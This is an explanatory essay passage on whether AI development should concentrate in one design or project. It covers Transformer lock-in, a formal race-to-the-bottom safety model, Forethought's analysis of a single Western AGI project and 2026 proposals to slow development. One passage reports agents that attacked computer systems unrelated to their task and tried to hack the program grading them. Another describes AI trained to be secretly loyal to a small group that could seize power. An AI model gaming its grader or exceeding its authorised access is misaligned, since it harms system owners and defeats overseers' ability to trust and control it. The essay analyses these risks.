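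The Transformer's lead comes from performance as well as funding, though. It first replaced recurrent networks when both were small, and it kept improving as companies spent more. Decades of work on Cyc, by contrast, did not show that hand-written knowledge would lead to rapid learning. So we have good evidence that the Transformer was better than some rivals, but almost none about how it compares with designs that nobody has trained at more than a tiny scale.

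Because scaling is predictable, funders can get that evidence with fairly little computing power. Suppose the Transformer has an error score of 100 in a small run, and the score falls by 11% with every tenfold increase in computing power. A neglected design starts at 120, but its score falls by 15% each time. The neglected design does worse in runs up to 1,000 times the original size and matches the Transformer only at 10,000 times. But its faster improvement would already be visible in the smaller runs. Four runs, at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 times the original size, would together use about 11% as much computing power as one run at 10,000 times.

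This test has two weaknesses. A trend can change at a larger scale, and a design that doesn't predict text has no score that researchers can compare directly with a language model's. To compare LeCun's systems with language models, for instance, researchers would need to give both the same task, such as planning a robot's movements in an unfamiliar room. Such tests would still cost a small fraction of what companies spend on their largest models.

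If the field has settled on the Transformer too early, this will become clear only when the Transformer stops improving or another design overtakes it. Neither had happened by December 2026. Neglecting other designs may have delayed progress toward AGI by several years, as Chollet believes, or hardly at all, because reaching AGI soon requires only one design that works. It is easier to argue for testing alternatives than to argue that the field chose badly, since a funder can accept that the Transformer was the best bet and still pay for a few runs to find out what it is missing.

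## Does the answer change when safety counts as well as speed?

The original argument for concentrating effort treated a faster singularity as good, but Yudkowsky later came to see AI itself as the main danger. In 2023 he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. Two years later he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an international ban on developing superhuman AI. Goertzel, who had also wanted researchers to share a common core, calls the book's thesis "extremely incorrect" in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (2026).

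The number of projects affects both when AI arrives and how carefully people build it, so someone who wants AI to arrive later can't simply reverse the earlier advice. Spreading effort across many projects may delay AI, but ten rivals may each skip safety work to finish first, while a single project could stop for a year without anyone overtaking it.

### Why rivals might cut corners

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of such a race:

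- There are n teams. Each has an ability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ (the Greek letter mu).
- Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI. It succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

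The teams' enmity, e, ranges from 0, where they don't mind who wins, to 1, where they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. µ measures how much ability matters compared with taking risks. If µ is 10, a team gains one point by dropping all its precautions, while abilities can differ by up to ten points. If µ is 0.5, doing so can make up for any difference in ability.

Each team chooses the safety level that suits it best, given what the others do. Suppose first that nobody knows how able any team is, including their own. If one team lowers s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Each extra win is worth s·e, because a rival would otherwise have won. The cost is an extra risk of ε, but the team bears it only if it wins, which happens with probability 1/n. The gain and the cost balance when

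s = µ/(e·n),

up to the maximum of 1. Safety falls as n rises because each team is less likely to be the one whose carelessness causes the disaster.

If the teams know each other's abilities, the result depends on the best team's lead over the second, Δ. The second team can win only by cutting its safety below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety level. It would then succeed with a probability of about s − Δ, whereas letting the leader win gives it an expected payoff of s(1 − e). The leader can therefore raise s to Δ/e without giving the second team a reason to undercut it. At e = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, and a team with no lead takes no precautions.

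The table shows the chance of disaster that these formulas give when µ = 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only its own ability | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% | 45% |

More enmity and more knowledge raise the risk here. Adding teams can also raise it, but sometimes lowers it. When each team knows only its own ability, only weak teams neglect safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. At µ = 6 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%.

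These results depend on the strong assumptions that the race has one winner, that the teams choose their precautions only once, and that they know exactly how much risk each shortcut adds. They also assume that no government intervenes and that nobody learns from a smaller accident. The most important assumption is that any team can make its AI completely safe by accepting a delay. A single team with no rivals would accept the delay, so a merged project is perfectly safe by assumption. In reality, nobody knows how to make a superhuman AI safe, and a monopoly could cause a disaster through ignorance or overconfidence.

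AI companies in 2026 are closest to the bottom row of the table, since they publish test scores and are only weeks apart. If the formula for that case applied literally, the leader would take almost no precautions. But companies do spend money on safety, perhaps because they don't expect the next model to end the race. The pressure to skip precautions could become much stronger if they came to believe it would.

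In this model, safety is also a reason to concentrate on a particular design, because µ depends partly on the technology. Armstrong and colleagues suggest steering research towards approaches where cutting corners brings little advantage. With five teams that know everything about one another and e = 1, raising µ from 2 to 5 lowers the risk from 67% to 39%. Reducing the number of teams from five to two instead lowers it to 42%, so in this case choosing a better design helps about as much as merging projects.

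### One Western project or several?

People have proposed a single project for opposite reasons. In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project so that the United States could reach AGI first. A year earlier, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis had proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would put the most advanced AI development in one international body and stop it everywhere else.

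In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compared having one Western project with having several. By "Western" they mostly meant American. A government could create a single project by merging the companies or by closing all but the leader.

They expected a single project to reduce racing between Western companies, though perhaps not by much. Teams inside one project can still compete, and regulation could restrain separate companies. Rivalry can also improve safety if companies look for faults in one another's systems or publish safety research to appear responsible. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes one way this happens in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that once a few have done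 so, the other companies almost always take more interest in that practice. Amodei benefits from this account and doesn't say how many cases support it.

The effect on racing with China is harder to predict. A larger American lead would leave more time to slow down near the end, much as a larger Δ allows more precautions in the race model. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Merging four equal labs might eventually add nine or ten months to that lead. But China might respond by pooling its own projects, trying harder to steal the American AI, or blockading Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips. Forethought also warns that stopping would be politically harder for a project created to beat China, even with a long lead.

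Hadshar and Davidson worried most about concentration of power. Competing companies have to sell their best AI to keep up, which gives the rest of the world access to it. A monopoly could keep its strongest systems for itself. It would also work more closely with the government, and fewer outside experts would be able to notice if someone had trained its AI to be secretly loyal to a small group. In the worst case, that group could use the AI to seize power permanently.

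A well-designed project could reduce these dangers. For example, it could do only the basic training and safety tests, then let many companies adapt the models and compete to sell them. The law could forbid the project from lobbying politicians or investing in the media. But these protections would depend on government policy, and Forethought points out that officials could later withdraw them. Separate companies, by contrast, share their AI because they would otherwise lose customers.

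A single project would have fewer systems to secure and could use the government's strongest defences. It would also be a more attractive target, so attackers might strike earlier and with more resources. Forethought thinks merging projects is more likely to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which has the means and would have an even stronger motive.

They tentatively concluded that centralising would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power. They stressed that they were very uncertain, and thought that how well either arrangement was run mattered more than the number of projects.

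Critics have made several good objections:

- Several projects may be only as secure as the weakest of them, since a thief needs to succeed only once. More people would also know secrets that they could leak.
- A human dictatorship is a danger only if people can control the AI. Forethought put the chance of catastrophe from AI that people fail to control below 10%, and hadn't modelled how the two risks compare. Someone who puts it at 50% could accept the rest of the analysis and still favour one project.
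- The comparison should hold the AI's capability fixed instead of the date, because the risks depend mostly on capability. If a merged project reaches dangerous AI sooner, everyone else has less time to prepare. This objection makes merging look worse.

The result also depends on who would run the project. A government that managed a single project badly would probably regulate several companies badly too, so both arrangements need competent officials.

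Forethought disputes the claim, which some people use to support a single project, that one will emerge anyway. If training an AGI costs $100 billion and the market is worth $250 billion a year, two companies could split the first year's revenue and both make a profit, unless competition drove prices down too far. A government could also stop one company from pulling far ahead by making it sell rivals the trained weights of models built with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. Effective computing power, which counts better software as well as more chips, has recently grown about twentyfold a year, so this would limit the leader's advantage to roughly nine months.

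### Faults that projects share

Today's leading companies all build on the Transformer and train it in similar ways, so their AIs may share a dangerous fault. Suppose five projects each build an AI with a 10% chance of a fault that could cause a catastrophe.

| | Independent faults | One fault shared by all |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one AI is dangerous | 41% | 10% |
| Chance that all five are dangerous | 0.001% | 10% |

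Which row matters depends on whether safe AIs can contain a dangerous one. If they can't, each independent project adds another chance of catastrophe, and five projects with different designs are worse than five with the same one. Some critics of Forethought's conclusion favour fewer projects for this reason. If safe AIs can contain a dangerous one, the worst outcome is for all five to fail together, and different designs protect strongly against that. Amodei expects carefully built AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly, which makes the second row more important.

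In the search for a design that works, one success was enough and failures only wasted effort, so this conflict did not arise. When failures can kill people, a planner might want to test many designs in the laboratory but put few into use.

A single project could build several designs and release only one that passes its safety tests. Suppose each AI has a 10% chance of a dangerous fault, and a test catches 80% of these faults and never rejects a safe AI. An AI that passes then has a 2.2% chance of a dangerous fault. If five projects each release an AI that has passed the same test, and their faults are independent, the chance that at least one is dangerous is about 10%. The single project would also have less reason to keep adjusting its favourite design until it barely passed, because it could use another design instead.

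Testing several designs for safety within one merged project would be expensive. Some faults appear only in very capable models, so the project would have to train each design at close to full size. A manager under pressure to finish might also cut the alternative designs first. A merger would make these tests possible, but someone would have to set aside a budget for them and protect that budget. A government could instead pay for such tests at separate companies.

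There is some evidence that having separate companies hasn't prevented shared faults. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He says that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

The Transformer may not be the main cause of the cheating, though. The companies also share training methods that reward high scores, and any AI trained this way might learn to cheat. They may also test their agents in similarly insecure environments. Researchers could check whether architecture matters by training different designs with the same rewards and counting how often each tries to cheat. If all of them cheat equally often, a new architecture won't solve the problem, and the companies need better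 training or tests.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

A company can also promise to give up its own project in favour of a safer one. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it was concerned that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would agree the details case by case, but it would typically step aside when the other project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

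In the race model, a company that meant this would have close to zero enmity towards a careful rival, and no reason to cut corners to beat it. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was careful enough and close enough to success. The promise also applies only if the rival gets close before OpenAI does. When companies are level, as OpenAI and Anthropic were in October 2026, each can say that this condition hasn't been met.

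The charter, including this promise, was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026. OpenAI has also published newer principles. According to index.vn's *openai updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*, their commitments are vaguer, with more suggestions for the whole industry and fewer promises about OpenAI's own actions. In its June public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) said that five of these principles guide it. So OpenAI hasn't withdrawn the promise, but a rival would be unwise to rely on it. OpenAI still competes with Anthropic and Google.

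### Slowing down without merging

The most prominent proposals of autumn 2026 would coordinate separate companies instead of combining them. In September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence". According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, all of them voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

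OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, went further on 30 November. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). But they don't want to end competition between companies, which OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says helps prevent a concentration of power. OpenAI shares Forethought's main worry here, though it also has a commercial reason to oppose a monopoly that it might not run.

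Amodei proposed a three-part plan in September. Companies would give outside evaluators about the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and governments would seek an agreement with China. In the race model, the race becomes more dangerous when companies know more about their rivals' ability. But evaluators would mainly report on safety, and a company is more likely to keep to an agreement if it can see that its rivals are doing the same.

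On the same day as OpenAI's proposal, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. The delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, while the company improved the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported both the announcement and Amodei's call for new laws.

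He also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable model to help build the next one, which would slow recursive self-improvement directly. If each new model takes three months to build, a three-month wait would double the length of each round to six months. If AI later cuts the building time to one month, the same wait would quadruple the length of each round to four months. The real effect would be smaller, because older models could still help during the wait. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day version.

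*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes several people who wrote *AI 2027*. The estimates are all medians with wide uncertainty.

| Measure | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later |
| 14-day waiting period throughout a takeoff | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, and of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
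| 60–90-day waiting period for every improvement | The same two milestones arrive about 2 months and 3.5–5 months later |

The first figure is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, though Lifland thinks it is slightly too low. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The figure and Amodei's description can both be right, because six weeks may be enough for a company to lose its place among its rivals but barely change when dangerous AI arrives. The delay is some evidence that a company in a close race will still take precautions that put it at a disadvantage, which the race model with full information would not predict.

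Amodei and Lifland differ most over how much time safety research needs. Amodei believes even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he fears authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If negotiations failed and China were determined to race, he would want American companies to resume research as slowly as they could without losing the race.

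American companies could use their existing lead to slow down together if Amodei is right, and a merger might add some useful months. But if Lifland is right, no merger would provide enough time, and an agreement with China matters far more than the number of American projects. Fewer projects would make such an agreement easier to check, but a government could get some of the same benefit by requiring every company to get one central body's approval before training a significantly more capable model, as Forethought suggests.
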